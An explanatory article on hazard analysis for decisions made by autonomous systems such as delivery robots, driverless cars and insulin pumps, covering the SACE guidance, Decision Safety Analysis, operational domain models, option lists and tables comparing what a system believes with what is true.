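# Hazard analysis of decisions made by autonomous systems

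## What is analysed when a machine makes the decision

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that identifies how a system could cause harm, so that its designers can remove or reduce the hazards before the system goes into use. Engineers have long used it on aircraft, cars and factory robots, which a person usually controls or supervises. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) defines an autonomous system as one that can take decisions free from direct human control. For example, a driverless car chooses when to enter a roundabout, an autonomous insulin pump whether to change the dose, and a delivery robot what to do about a box left in a corridor. Hazard analysis of such systems has to cover these choices as well as the machinery, identifying which choices could hurt someone and in which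 circumstances.

### Basic terms

Most of the vocabulary is older than autonomous systems. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. In an autonomous system, a hazard is a state or behaviour that could lead to harm in some circumstances, such as a robot travelling at full speed towards a corner where somebody may be standing. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can then avoid or limit the harm.

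"Safe" has a weaker meaning in engineering than in ordinary speech. The ISO/IEC guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and the tolerable level is whatever people accept in a given context, based on the current values of their society. The public often takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, which ISO/IEC call a misunderstanding, since every product carries some risk. Finding forty hazards in a delivery robot therefore does not show that the robot is unsafe. Hawkins and colleagues do not set the tolerable level themselves, but take a definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input from elsewhere. They warn that a direct comparison with a human-operated equivalent may be a poor way to arrive at that definition, because people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous machine.

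The European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, also defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, although the annex with its safety requirements counts only injury and damage to health. Manufacturers must assess a machine's risks before they sell it. If the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve in use, they must also make it possible to record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems and to keep those data for a year. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. It leaves most road vehicles to other legislation.

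The analysis itself uses three more terms. A hazardous scenario is a task, a state of the environment and a decision that together could lead to harm. A safety requirement is a testable statement of what the system or its surroundings must do to prevent or reduce a hazard. *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022) gives the example of a requirement that a delivery robot slow to 0.25 metres per second when it approaches a blind corner. A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. It is for the people who must decide whether to deploy the system, and sometimes for a regulator.

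### Sensing, understanding, deciding and acting

To find where a decision could go wrong, an analyst first needs a model of how the system makes it. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as repeating a cycle of four steps.

1. The system senses its environment. A barometer on an aircraft, for instance, measures atmospheric pressure.
2. It understands the environment by working out something more abstract from those measurements. Pressure yields altitude, after corrections for air temperature and for areas of high and low pressure. The measured and derived properties together form a world model, the system's internal picture of its situation.
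3. It decides on a course of action that serves its purpose, given that picture.
4. It acts. The action changes the environment, the system itself or both, and the next round of sensing picks up the result.

An accident can begin at any of these steps. The barometer may be faulty, the correction for temperature may be wrong, or the aircraft may calculate its altitude correctly and still take a bad course.

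People tend to confuse the second step, understanding, with the third, deciding. For example, "the robot decided there was nothing there" describes a failure of understanding. Hawkins and colleagues count a mobile robot's detection of a static object as understanding. The decision is whether to slow down, go round the object or stop. Similarly, an insulin pump first establishes that a patient's blood sugar is rising, which is understanding, and then decides whether to increase the infusion, decrease it, hold it steady or stop it. Holding it steady is also a decision, and it can injure the patient by delaying treatment.

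The two kinds of error need different remedies. If the pump registers the rise correctly but leaves the infusion unchanged, a better glucose sensor would not help the patient, because the fault lies in the rule or algorithm that picked the option. If the robot drives into a glass door because its laser scanner cannot register transparent material, the remedy is a different sensor or a map with the door marked on it, since the decision to carry on was reasonable for the empty corridor in its world model. McDermid and colleagues therefore use one analysis to find errors in the world model that could lead to a hazardous decision, and another to find decisions that would be undesirable even if the world model were perfect.

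Hawkins and colleagues start their analysis from the decision. They argue that faulty understanding may be a cause, but the system's choice ultimately determines whether the outcome is safe. This is partly a matter of where to begin, since a decision based on a false understanding may look faultless when judged by the information the system had. Starting from the decision keeps the analysis short, because analysts then need to consider a perception error only if some decision depends on it.

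### What changes without an operator

In a conventional system, a person performs the two middle steps, forming a mental picture from the information instruments supply and then choosing what to do. Osborne and colleagues point out that software that appeared to decide was following rules a human had fixed in the design, or making suggestions a human could overrule. Safety engineers could therefore treat good judgement as a question of human factors, the study of how people perform in technical systems. They secured it through procedures, training and supervision.

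Without an operator, those measures have nobody to act on. The design must now supply whatever a trained driver or nurse would have contributed, so somebody has to work out beforehand what a good decision would be and write it down as a requirement. Osborne and colleagues describe this as a shift from a human-factors issue to a purely technical one. "Purely" may be a little strong, since people still load the robot, walk in front of it and maintain it, but an operator no longer makes the judgement at the moment of choice.

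The operator also used to handle situations that nobody had foreseen, because a person can draw on general knowledge and usually do something sensible. Machines can perform very well on specific tasks, but Osborne and colleagues argued in 2022 that their ability to generalise to unanticipated situations was limited, and that this introduced many new causes of hazards.

On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reports that driverless cars froze mid-ride and disrupted traffic. Waymo had planned for dark signals. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that the company's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a vehicle could also request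 a confirmation check before it chose, and so many did so at once that a backlog formed and some waited for an answer on streets that were already congested. Waymo had found the checks effective in smaller outages, and an analysis of one car at one dark junction would probably have found the design acceptable too. A human driver held up at one of those junctions would have looked around and gone when it was clear, but the driverless fleet needed a design change. Waymo began sending its vehicles information about regional outages so that they could proceed more decisively.

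Under the European Union regulation, a mobile machine that works without an operator's permanent interaction must, where relevant, have a remote supervisor, but the supervisor does not take the operator's place. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while it is carrying out the supervisor's orders.

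Autonomy is only part of the difficulty. The Docklands Light Railway in London has run autonomously for years, and McDermid and colleagues count such railways as having good safety records. Barriers keep people off the tracks and signalling controls train movements, so trains meet few situations, most of them known. Established techniques suit such a system. They work less well when a system has to make its own decisions in a place that its designers can neither close off nor fully describe, such as a city street or an occupied building.

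### The case for examining decisions directly

Osborne and colleagues argued that existing methods did not adequately cover machine decisions. The extensive research on human decision-making did not transfer to machines, and the extensive work on building and verifying machine decisions generally relied on someone already knowing what safe behaviour was. The second problem is more serious, because verification compares a system with a specification and so cannot reveal that the specification omits a case such as blind corners.

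The York group also considered established techniques of hazard analysis. These include HAZOP, in which a team applies prompts called guide words to a design, and STPA, which searches for control actions that are unsafe in context. Their detailed objections concern a version of HAZOP for robots that works from diagrams of use cases and of the messages passed between components. They found that these diagrams did not make the decisions explicit and gave the analyst no defined start and end points. Applying guide words to everything in the diagrams also produced a great deal of analysis without bringing out the hazards of most concern. They make no comparable argument against STPA in the paper, so their case is stronger against one family of methods than against older methods in general. They also did not want to discard the existing techniques. Their own proposal, Decision Safety Analysis,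 uses a table to find the dangerous decisions and then applies HAZOP to the steps that lead to them. McDermid and colleagues likewise write of supplementing established safety engineering.

Decision Safety Analysis feeds into SACE, the wider guidance by Hawkins and colleagues. SACE came out of the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which was funded by the Lloyd's Register Foundation, according to the Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance*. The first issue appeared in July 2022. The University of York's *New system-level guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems published* (2022) presented it as the first methodology to define a detailed process for building a safety case for an autonomous system. Version 1.1, of July 2026, mainly revised the last of the eight stages, on verification. The second stage identifies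 hazardous scenarios, after the system's operating context has been defined.

SACE is guidance and has no legal force. It assumes that a conventional safety process runs alongside it to address hazards such as a battery fire. It covers activities before deployment, but not safety management during operation or legal and ethical questions. A companion document, AMLAS, covers components built using machine learning. SACE treats one autonomous system at a time. It considers how that system interacts with others, but not the additional problems that arise when several collaborate.

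### The delivery robot

The worked example in Osborne and colleagues is a set of small robots that carry packages around a university building. An occupant can call a robot from anywhere inside and send it with a package to somebody else. The building has three floors of offices, laboratories, meeting rooms and rest areas, and a large central goods lift serves them all. Visitors arrive at a reception area in a shared atrium, so the robots also meet people who have never seen one before.

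A building management system controls the climate, lighting, doors and lift, so the robot has to communicate with it to open a door or change floors. A central server, Robot HQ, allocates tasks among the robots, but each robot controls its own movement. Safety therefore depends partly on equipment outside the robot, and some of the safety requirements apply to the building.

A delivery consists of four tasks: requesting a robot, loading the package, travelling to the destination and unloading the package. In a similar office example, Hawkins and colleagues specify that the robot cannot load or unload itself and relies on a person to load it safely. A journey can begin only if a robot is available, has enough charge and can reach both the sender and the receiver. Most of the difficulty is in the travelling, when the robot may meet a moving or static object, a forbidden zone, a doorway, the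 lift or a blind corner.

The University of York's *Working in harmony with robots* describes a plan for its Institute for Safe Autonomy to start with one robot carrying items between parts of the building and add others until a connected team served the whole building. Such a team has hazards beyond those of its individual robots, so an analysis that applies SACE to each robot separately would need to be extended to cover them.

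### The form of a hazardous scenario

Osborne and colleagues write every hazardous scenario in the same form, which SACE keeps almost unchanged. One of those they found for the delivery robot has these parts:

- Task: the robot is travelling to its destination.
- State of the environment: it is approaching a blind corner, and a static object lies in its intended path.
- Decision: the robot continues at its current speed.

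Removing any one part of the scenario eliminates the hazard or changes it into a different one. For example, the robot should continue at its current speed if the corridor is empty and straight. The hazard can also arise when nothing is broken, so a search confined to failed components could miss it.

The description of a scenario should include only the features of the environment that bear on the decision. For a passenger shuttle about to enter a British roundabout, a cyclist on the roundabout to its right is relevant, but a pedestrian on the footpath 20 metres behind is not. The description should also exclude the system's belief state, which is what its world model holds at that moment. Hawkins and colleagues treat a false belief as a possible cause of the scenario, and one scenario may have several causes.

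### Steps of the analysis

Decision Safety Analysis has five steps, and SACE adds a check on the result:

1. Identify the features of the environment that matter to the task.
2. Find the points at which the system must choose, and list its options at each.
3. Combine each option with what is actually the case and with what the system believes to be the case.
4. Work out the outcome of each combination, and write the dangerous ones as hazardous scenarios.
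5. Look for the causes of those scenarios, and define design changes or safety requirements that deal with them.
6. Check, by independent review or further analysis such as simulation, whether any hazardous scenarios are missing.

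## Describing the environment, the decision points and the options

The first two steps of Decision Safety Analysis produce a description of the environment, a diagram of each task with the decision points marked, and a list of the options at each point. In the later steps, the team only combines and judges what these documents contain, so a feature or option it leaves out at this stage will probably stay out of the analysis.

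### The operational domain model

The operational domain model describes the conditions, places, people and objects within which the developers intend the system to operate safely. The car industry usually calls it the operational design domain, but does not agree on what the term covers. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, collected six definitions. One covers only the conditions in which a particular driving feature should function, while another includes everything a vehicle can meet on the road. Partly because of this confusion, they proposed their own model for all kinds of autonomous system.

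Their model has an operational part and a domain part. The operational part specifies when and for how long the system may run, and any restrictions the customer imposes. The domain part describes the surroundings: weather, light, sound and objects. Objects are static or dynamic, and the dynamic ones include people, animals and machines. The first version for the York delivery robots was short. The robots would run for part of a normal working day, and stairways and toilets were off limits. The building consisted of rooms, corridors, stairs and a lift, and the rooms had walls, floors and doors.

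That model includes the stairs even though the robots are not allowed to use them. Planned routes avoid the stairs, but a robot that has lost track of its position can still reach the top step. A feature therefore belongs in the model if the robot could plausibly encounter it, even if no delivery requires it.

The model limits what the developers can claim about a capability, because the safety case gives no assurance for that capability outside the model. They can make the analysis easier by narrowing the model, for example by excluding operation in the dark, but the system must then be able to recognise when it has become dark.

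### How much detail to include

Hawkins and colleagues regard the level of detail as one of the main difficulties. In an office, "wall" and "door" are too coarse. The model should also give the material, because a laser scanner may not register a translucent door. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, they list children and adults separately instead of listing "people". This distinction affects how bad a collision would be. The same impact from an office robot, for example, might bruise an adult but break a small child's bones.

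Adding detail to the description of the environment multiplies the number of possible states. A corridor described by five features has 32 states if each feature has two possible values, and 7,776 if each has six. The analyst has to examine every option in each state, even though most of the extra states would make no difference to safety.

Osborne and Hawkins compare two ways of building the model. The exhaustive way classifies every object that could appear, down to a person's height, clothing and headgear or a cabinet's colour and texture. They reject it because each entry tends to become a requirement to detect and classify that object. The designers may then build capabilities that nobody needs, or fit a detection algorithm too closely to its training data.

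They prefer to start with a minimal description, which for an office covers people and machines that move, furniture, and the fabric of the building. The team adds detail only when a design decision or a safety analysis shows that it matters. Their example is moisture, which may be dangerous as water on the floor that reduces grip or as droplets that obscure a lens. The entry stays as "moisture", without subdivisions such as "rainfall", until the designers have chosen the tyres and the camera, because these determine which danger matters.

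In the York project, the first analysis produced a requirement to detect certain static objects that might be difficult for sensors to detect. After selecting its sensors, the team added a cardboard box, a five-castor office chair and a transparent container to the model. It then tested the sensors on all three in a laboratory, varying the level, angle and temperature of the light. No single sensor detected all three objects under all lighting conditions, so the team added a requirement for a minimum set of working sensors.

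Starting with a small model is more practical, but someone has to notice later which distinctions it lacks. If the model contains only the word "door", analysing it will not by itself show that the door's material matters. At York the choice of sensors prompted that question, and Osborne and Hawkins have so far shown the approach on only one application. A team that follows them would benefit from recording which distinctions it left out and why, so that it can reconsider them if the sensors change.

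### Interactions outside the task

A delivery involves a sender, a receiver, some doors and perhaps the lift. On the way the robot will also meet things unrelated to the delivery, such as a passer-by, a guide dog or a wet floor. Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014), in *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, call these non-mission interactions and suggest that coping with them may make up most of what an autonomous robot has to do.

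The idea came from an ordinary hazard analysis. In 2011 a team at Bristol Robotics Laboratory held six sessions on the design of a robot waiter, which would take an order, fetch the drink and bring it to the customer. The team went through the robot's tasks with the guide words of SHARD, an established method for computer-based systems. This produced useful requirements, such as a proximity sensor to stop the arm driving into the bar table. But the discussion kept moving from the robot's faults to its surroundings, because the team could not judge a failure without knowing what the robot might hit. A robot that crosses a room too fast does little harm if it knocks over a chair but may do a great deal if it hits a child. The guide words applied to the robot's internal design and did not help the team identify hazards around it, so the only outside features that came up were those already in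 the task description.

The team's answer was Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis, which starts from the surroundings. The analysts work through a fixed set of headings and ask what the robot could meet under each:

- Environmental features are the background: types of area, floor surfaces, features such as walls and doors, ambient conditions such as light and temperature, and a category for anything else.
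- Obstacles and simple objects have no purpose of their own. The analysts sort them by shape into points, lines, surfaces and volumes, and sort volumes further by whether they are fixed, movable or moving. A trailing cable is a line, for example, and a spilt drink is a surface.
- Agents move with a purpose. They include automatic machines, other robots, animals and people.

Analysts sort objects by shape because a list of named objects would never end, whereas anything the robot perceives as an object must look like a point, a line, a surface or a volume. The headings are meant to cover every category, and the analysts supply the examples. For each example, they record the normal interaction, how it could fail, what would result and what might prevent the failure. For the York building, they might list a freshly mopped floor under "surface", a visitor's child in the atrium under "agent" and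 a bag left against a desk under "volume". Osborne and colleagues mention the bag because it can block the robot's view and create a temporary blind corner.

Dogramadzi and colleagues partly applied the method to each of three robots. At a workshop in September 2011, four people spent less than two hours on a robot waiter. They found that liquid or broken glass on the floor could make it slip or disrupt its estimate of its position, and that a doorstep could tip it over onto someone. The worksheet for a second robot, which searches collapsed buildings, covers fires that the robot fails to detect and drops that it drives over, with remedies ranging from better scanning to hooks on its back to catch the edge. The most extensive trial was a master's project on a robot that guides elderly residents around a care home. The student's list included staircases, spilt food, people on stretchers and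 children who play with the robot.

Participants said the method made them consider things they might otherwise have missed. But they needed the researchers' help to finish the survey, ignored one column of the worksheet and, in one session, filled in the rows in a rather chaotic order. The search-and-rescue exercise suffered because nobody there knew rescue work well enough to judge the hazards with confidence. The care-home list came from brainstorming, and the researchers would not accept it for a commercial product without a survey of an actual home. They had hoped to keep the robot's mission from biasing the analysis, but found that analysts still had to know the robot's general tasks. On this evidence, the method helps people think of hazards, but the trials did not measure how many the participants missed.

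Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021), in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, acknowledge that nobody had derived the headings from first principles, so there was no proof that they were complete. Feedback from later workshops was generally positive, but it came mostly from robotics researchers and students, and few participants practised safety engineering. The number of combinations could also make the method impractical. They therefore began to rebuild the headings on a formal ontology, a strict classification of the kinds of thing that exist and the relations between them. They still expected gaps when the general categories were applied to a real setting; for example, one can list junctions, bends and straight sections, but not every road that could be made from them. They hoped the ontology would show where the gaps were.

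### From a scenario to an activity diagram

The domain model lists what is in the environment, and a scenario adds what happens there. Safety engineers distinguish a scenario, which is a sequence of events, from a scene, which is a snapshot. For example, a scene might be a robot in an office corridor that staff also use, and a scenario might begin there with the robot and a member of staff approaching the same right-angled bend from opposite sides.

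In *Defining operating scenarios*, Hawkins recommends making scenarios for cars as simple as possible, so that a manageable number covers the domain, while keeping every characteristic that may affect the hazards. He warns against relying on lists of driving skills, such as detecting and responding to static obstacles. A hazard analysis also needs the traffic and conditions in which the car must use those skills. Analysts can draw on expert knowledge, collision databases, recordings from vehicles fitted with sensors, and shared libraries of scenarios. They should include unexpected but predictable problems, such as impaired vision or weakened brakes.

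Even one indoor scenario is hard to describe in prose. Osborne and Hawkins list twelve conditions that may arise while a robot follows its planned path, from poor lighting and transparent doors to a flat battery, all joined by "and/or". If each condition is either present or absent, there are 4,096 combinations. They and their York colleagues therefore draw an activity diagram, a type of flow chart that shows the steps of a task and where it branches.

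For the robot's journey, the analyst would build the diagram like this:

1. Fix the start and the end. The start is often the event that triggers the scenario, here the robot's acceptance of a job, and the end is the point at which it has succeeded, here arrival. The analyst also writes down the preconditions, such as sufficient battery charge.
2. Set out the steps in between, such as planning a route and following it.
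3. Mark the understanding points, where the robot needs a fact about its surroundings. Each takes the form of a question with a yes or no answer, such as "Is there an object in the planned path?"
4. Mark the decision points, where the robot must choose what to do, and attach the options to each.
5. Check every step against the domain model for people, objects or conditions that the robot may meet there.

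In Osborne and colleagues' diagrams, a plain diamond is an understanding point, a diamond labelled "DP" is a decision point and a circle is an option. Part of their diagram for the journey contains questions about a moving object, a forbidden zone and a blind corner. If the answer is "yes", the robot reaches a decision point, and if it is "no", the robot continues its journey. The options at a decision point lead towards a successful or a hazardous outcome.

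The analyst can now take one question at a time instead of thousands of combinations, but some dangers depend on two answers at once, such as a person walking towards a blind corner. Osborne and colleagues partly address this by adding combinations back by hand, and their worked table covers a blind corner with a static object behind it. They leave the robot's simultaneous and sequential decisions to future work.

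### Activity diagrams and the alternatives

The York group chose activity diagrams after considering the approach in *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (Guiochet, 2016), which uses three other kinds of diagram from UML, a standard notation for designing software. A use case records what somebody wants from the system and under which conditions. A sequence diagram shows the messages that pass between the parts, in time order. A state machine diagram, which Guiochet adds when the system needs one, shows the system's modes and the events that move it between them.

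The York group found use cases and sequence diagrams unsuitable for analysing decisions, although it still used use cases to find the decision points. For example, when a robot meets a closed door, a sequence diagram would show the robot's request to the building management system and the reply that the door is open. It would not normally show that the robot could have waited, turned back or taken another corridor. An activity diagram can set these options side by side. However, a late or missing reply from the door is easier to see in a sequence diagram, an advantage missing from the group's argument.

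Any diagram a team picks limits what the team can find. Guiochet counted how often analysts used each guide word in PHRIENDS, a project on a mobile robot that has an arm and works alongside people. They never used "less than", which means that a component sends a message less often than intended, because the diagrams did not specify a frequency for any message.

State machines and behaviour trees are also worth considering, because engineers often write robot controllers in these forms and can then analyse the same model that runs on the robot. Dogramadzi and colleagues drew a state machine for their search-and-rescue robot. Once the robot has found a victim, it takes away a piece of rubble if the human rescuer offers it one, and starts clearing the area by itself if the rescuer points. An analyst can check what every event would do in each mode, including events for which the designer drew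 no arrow. Checking each mode suits a robot that should react to an obstacle differently when it is docking with its charger than when it is crossing the atrium.

A behaviour tree arranges conditions and actions in branches, which the controller checks repeatedly, usually in order of priority. A delivery robot's tree might make the robot stop if something is very close, steer round any other obstacle, and otherwise carry on. The order shows which action takes priority when two conditions hold at once, which the part of the York diagram described above does not show.

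Both forms contain only the choices that the designers made, so they leave out options that the designers rejected or never thought of. Hazard analysis needs those options as well, because it examines what would happen if the robot took the wrong one. A team that starts from a behaviour tree should therefore still list every option at each branch. If a system learned its behaviour from data, there may be no branches to start from.

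### Listing the options

Osborne and colleagues derive the options from what the system can control. The robot can change its own speed and direction, but it has no control over the blind corner or the cyclist. Hawkins and colleagues do the same for the insulin pump, which controls the infusion rate.

| System | Decision point | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | What to do about an object in its path | Continue at current speed; continue at reduced speed; change path to avoid the object; stop and wait |
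| Car turning right at a British roundabout | Whether to enter | Enter; stop and wait |
| Insulin pump | Whether to alter the infusion rate | Increase; decrease; maintain; stop |

The four options that Osborne and colleagues list for the robot do not cover every combination of speed and direction. Their robot takes the alternative route at its current speed, so the list leaves out changing path and slowing down at the same time, which seems a sensible way to pass a box in a corridor. It also leaves out reversing and speeding up. There may be good reasons for these omissions, such as software that makes reversing impossible, but the team should write them down.

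Speed and direction also do not cover all of this robot's options. It sends requests to the building management system to open doors and operate the lift, and one of its safety requirements is to give sound and light alerts near blind corners. Its options therefore include repeating the request at a doorway, and sounding the alert or staying silent at a corner. It is safer to start from every command the system can issue, although each added option makes the analysis longer, because the analyst later combines every option with the true state of the environment and with the system's belief about it.

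When listing options, teams most easily forget stopping and doing nothing. Engineers often think of stopping as the safe response to trouble, so they may not list it as a choice that could cause harm. Yet a car that brakes suddenly at an empty roundabout may be hit from behind, and the stationary Waymo cars in San Francisco blocked traffic. Osborne and colleagues rated stopping and waiting as "safe but inefficient" for a robot at a blind corner that hides an object. In a similar table for an object in the robot's path, Hawkins and colleagues marked the same option as a possible obstruction. Their label is more cautious for an occupied building, where someone may need the corridor to escape a fire. Doing nothing is just as easy to miss because the system issues no command when it makes that choice, so the list should include the pump's option to maintain the current rate.

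Another mistake is to label a perception step as a decision. For example, a diagram might have a decision point called "detect object", with the options "detect" and "fail to detect". The robot does not choose to fail, so these are not options. The team will find the hazard of a missed object but may overlook the case where the robot detects the object and drives on anyway. The team can avoid this mistake by checking that every option is a command the system could give. Osborne and colleagues mention a cancer-screening system that decides on a patient's referral. Judging that a scan looks suspicious would be understanding, while the options would be actions such as an urgent referral, a routine referral or no referral.

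Options can also be too coarse, especially when the system chooses from a continuous range. Osborne and colleagues give a shuttle at a roundabout the option of entering "at variations in speed", but creeping forward and accelerating into a gap pose different dangers to a cyclist. "Increase the infusion" is also too coarse, since a slight increase and a doubling of the rate could affect a patient very differently.

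For a moving robot, analysts can use stopping distance to decide where to divide the range of speeds. Stopping distance is the speed multiplied by the reaction time, plus the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. Suppose the robot reacts in half a second, brakes at 1 metre per second squared and can see half a metre past a blind corner. At 1 metre per second it needs a metre to stop. At 0.8 it needs 0.72 metres, so the robot would still hit a box just inside its view. At 0.25, the limit in the York requirement, it needs about 16 centimetres. The robot can stop within half a metre only below roughly 0.62 metres per second, so "continue at reduced speed" should be two options, one above that speed and one below it.

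Broad categories can be adequate if the boundary between them has a physical meaning. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) uses two speed bands for an automated vehicle in a depot. Below 10 miles per hour the vehicle can stop within 10 metres, and between 10 and 25 it needs more distance. The study combines these bands with two traffic situations, depending on whether the depot restricts people's access to the area where the vehicle operates. A team can examine the resulting four cases thoroughly. However, the upper band is wide. The vehicle carries about five times as much energy at 25 miles per hour as at 11, and the study describes an impact at 25 as potentially life-threatening. Judging the whole band by its top speed is cautious, but it cannot show whether a limit of 15 would be low enough.

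## Comparing what the system believes with what is true

The third step of Decision Safety Analysis examines each option under combinations of the real-world state, which is what is actually true, and the system's belief state. Saying that a robot "believes" there is an object ahead means only that its world model contains one. In the simplest form, each state is either yes or no, so each option has four combinations. The robot may register an object that is there, miss one that is there, register one that is not there, or correctly register nothing.

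After judging what would physically happen in each combination, the team looks for causes and remedies in the fifth and last step. Hawkins and colleagues keep the table in SACE but move most of this step to other stages. In SACE's third stage, the team sets requirements on behaviour that an observer could see from outside the system, and in the sixth it looks for dangerous failures in the chosen design. The team can therefore finish its list of scenarios before choosing any sensors. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest rating the severity of each outcome and noting what could make it worse, such as a wet floor where the wheels could slip.

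### The blind corner

Osborne and colleagues analyse a travelling robot that may have a blind corner ahead with a static object in its path. Their published extract covers 14 of the 16 combinations. The other two outcomes, marked with an asterisk below, are added here and follow from the reasoning in the other rows.

| Option | Corner and object are there, and the robot knows | Corner and object are there, and the robot is unaware | Neither is there, but the robot believes both are | Neither is there, and the robot believes neither is |
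|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at current speed | Hazardous: collision | Hazardous | Safe, but owing to a path-planning fault | Correct decision |
| Continue at reduced speed | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Safe, but owing to a path-planning fault | Safe, but owing to a path-planning fault |
| Take another route at current speed | Correct decision | Safe, but based on a false understanding | Safe, but owing to a path-planning fault | Safe, but owing to a path-planning fault* |
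| Stop and wait | Safe but inefficient | Safe but inefficient | Potentially unsafe: sudden stop | Potentially unsafe: sudden stop* |

The second asterisk marks a hazard because somebody walking close behind the robot does not expect it to stop in an open corridor. The danger is the same whether a false detection or a software fault made it stop.

For any one option, the first two columns have the same physical outcome, and so do the last two, because what the robot hits depends on what is there and what the robot does. The belief state explains why the robot did it, and the remedy depends on the reason. If the robot knows about the corner and carries on at full speed, a rule that it must slow down would help. If it doesn't know about the corner, the rule is useless because the robot won't apply it. Osborne and colleagues therefore require the building management system to enforce lower speeds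 near blind corners. That works for corners formed by walls but not for one formed by a bag left against a desk, so they also require the robot to know about the blind corners on its path. It could do this by detecting that its depth camera can't see as far as usual there.

Some of the labels are questionable. A robot that wrongly believes there is a blind corner and slows down for it has met the speed requirement, so the fault lies in its world model, not its path planning. The requirement that Osborne and colleagues attach to those rows, that the robot must not falsely detect blind corners, fits this reading better than their label does. They also call a belief in something absent a "false negative", but the usual term is false positive, or false detection, and a false negative is a missed detection. Perception engineers who receive the table need the right term because making a detector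 more sensitive usually reduces missed detections but increases false ones.

### Correct beliefs, bad choices and lucky outcomes

In the top left cell, the robot drives into the object even though its world model is right, so better sensors would not prevent the error. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, measured how often software agents make such errors. They gave 18 AI systems 19,663 situations from simulated households, customer service, web navigation and other tasks. For each situation, they asked the system which action to take next and, separately, factual questions such as whether the last action had succeeded. In the six most accurate systems, 73 to 85 per cent of the wrong actions occurred in situations where the system answered every factual question correctly.

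That share is high partly because these systems had all the facts right in at least 83 per cent of situations, so most errors would occur there whatever their cause. False beliefs still mattered, since OpenAI's GPT-6.1, the most accurate system, chose wrongly in about 10 per cent of situations when it had every fact right and in about 30 per cent when it had at least one wrong. But even perfect answers to the factual questions would probably not have prevented most of the bad choices. In the household tasks, telling one system its next sub-goal raised its accuracy by 16 percentage points, while no set of facts raised it by more than 5. These agents are not robots, and the questions may have missed facts on which the choice depended. Still, the results suggest that a team should not assume that good perception will lead to good decisions.

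A system can also act safely while holding a false belief. In the same six systems, the action was right in 62 to 70 per cent of the situations where at least one factual answer was wrong. The delivery robot, for example, might be unaware of an object in one corridor but happen to take another. A test that records only collisions would count that journey as a success, although the robot would hit the object if the other corridor were closed. Test engineers therefore need to record what the world model contained as well as what the robot did.

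Stopping is the only option that Osborne and colleagues rate as worse when nothing is there than when something is. Hawkins and colleagues expect that if the car brakes at an empty roundabout, a rear-end collision would be less severe than hitting a cyclist. But the danger of stopping depends on how hard the robot brakes and who is behind it. Somebody may be close behind at a real corner too, and a robot that detects a real object late may brake as hard as one that detects a phantom. A team could account for this by splitting stopping into a gradual halt and an emergency stop, and rating each in all four columns.

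### How the table grows

With k yes-or-no facts, there are 2ᵏ possible real-world states and 2ᵏ possible belief states, so the full table for m options has m × 2²ᵏ rows. Four options give 16 rows for one fact, 64 for two and 4,096 for five. Five facts are not many for an occupied corridor, where the presence of a person, an object, a doorway, a wet floor and a blind corner would already make five.

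The outcome depends only on the option and the real-world state, so the team can judge m × 2ᵏ outcomes instead of every row. With four options and five facts, that is 128 outcomes. The team then needs to consider the possible beliefs only where the outcome is dangerous. This works only if the options are specific enough that the belief doesn't change the movement itself, which is another reason to treat a gradual halt and an emergency stop as separate options.

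### Two facts in one pair of columns

Osborne and colleagues kept their table small in a different way. They name two facts, the blind corner and the static object, but give them a single pair of truth columns. They explain "true" as meaning that the corner is there or, for the belief state, that the robot knows it is. On that reading, the object is present in every row. In one row, the robot would then drive at full speed towards an object it could see, with no corner in the way, and they would be labelling this the correct decision. The table makes sense only if the corner and the object are always present or absent together, as the column headings above assume.

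Separate columns would give 64 rows, so 48 are missing. They include the most ordinary situation at a blind corner, in which the robot knows about the corner but not about what lies behind it. Suppose that both the corner and the object are there and the robot continues at its current speed. Its four possible beliefs then point to different faults:

| What the robot believes is there | Why it might not slow down | Where to look for a remedy |
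|---|---|---|
| Corner and object | It picks the wrong option | The decision rule |
| Corner only | It makes no allowance for what it cannot see | A speed limit at blind corners |
| Object only | It expects to see the object in time to brake | The map, or a check on how far the robot can see |
| Neither | It has no reason to slow down | The map, or a speed limit that the building enforces |

Treating the corner and the object as separate facts also changes an outcome. The published table rates reduced speed as hazardous even when the robot knows about the corner. But if the robot knew about the corner and not the object, it could slow to the York limit of 0.25 metres per second. At that speed it can stop within about 16 centimetres, so it could still stop when the object came into view. The rating is right only if the robot then fails to see the object or to brake.

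A team still has to decide which facts need their own columns. Li and colleagues designed a test for judging their factual questions that also applies here. They group all situations that have the same answers and check whether at least one action is correct in every situation in the group. Suppose the only fact in a robot's table is "object in path". A box in a wide corridor and a person lying across a narrow one both count as "yes". If the team requires a detour in the first case and a stop in the second, no action is correct in both, so the table lacks a fact. The check has to cover the whole group at once, because each pair of three situations may share a correct action even when no action is correct in all three.

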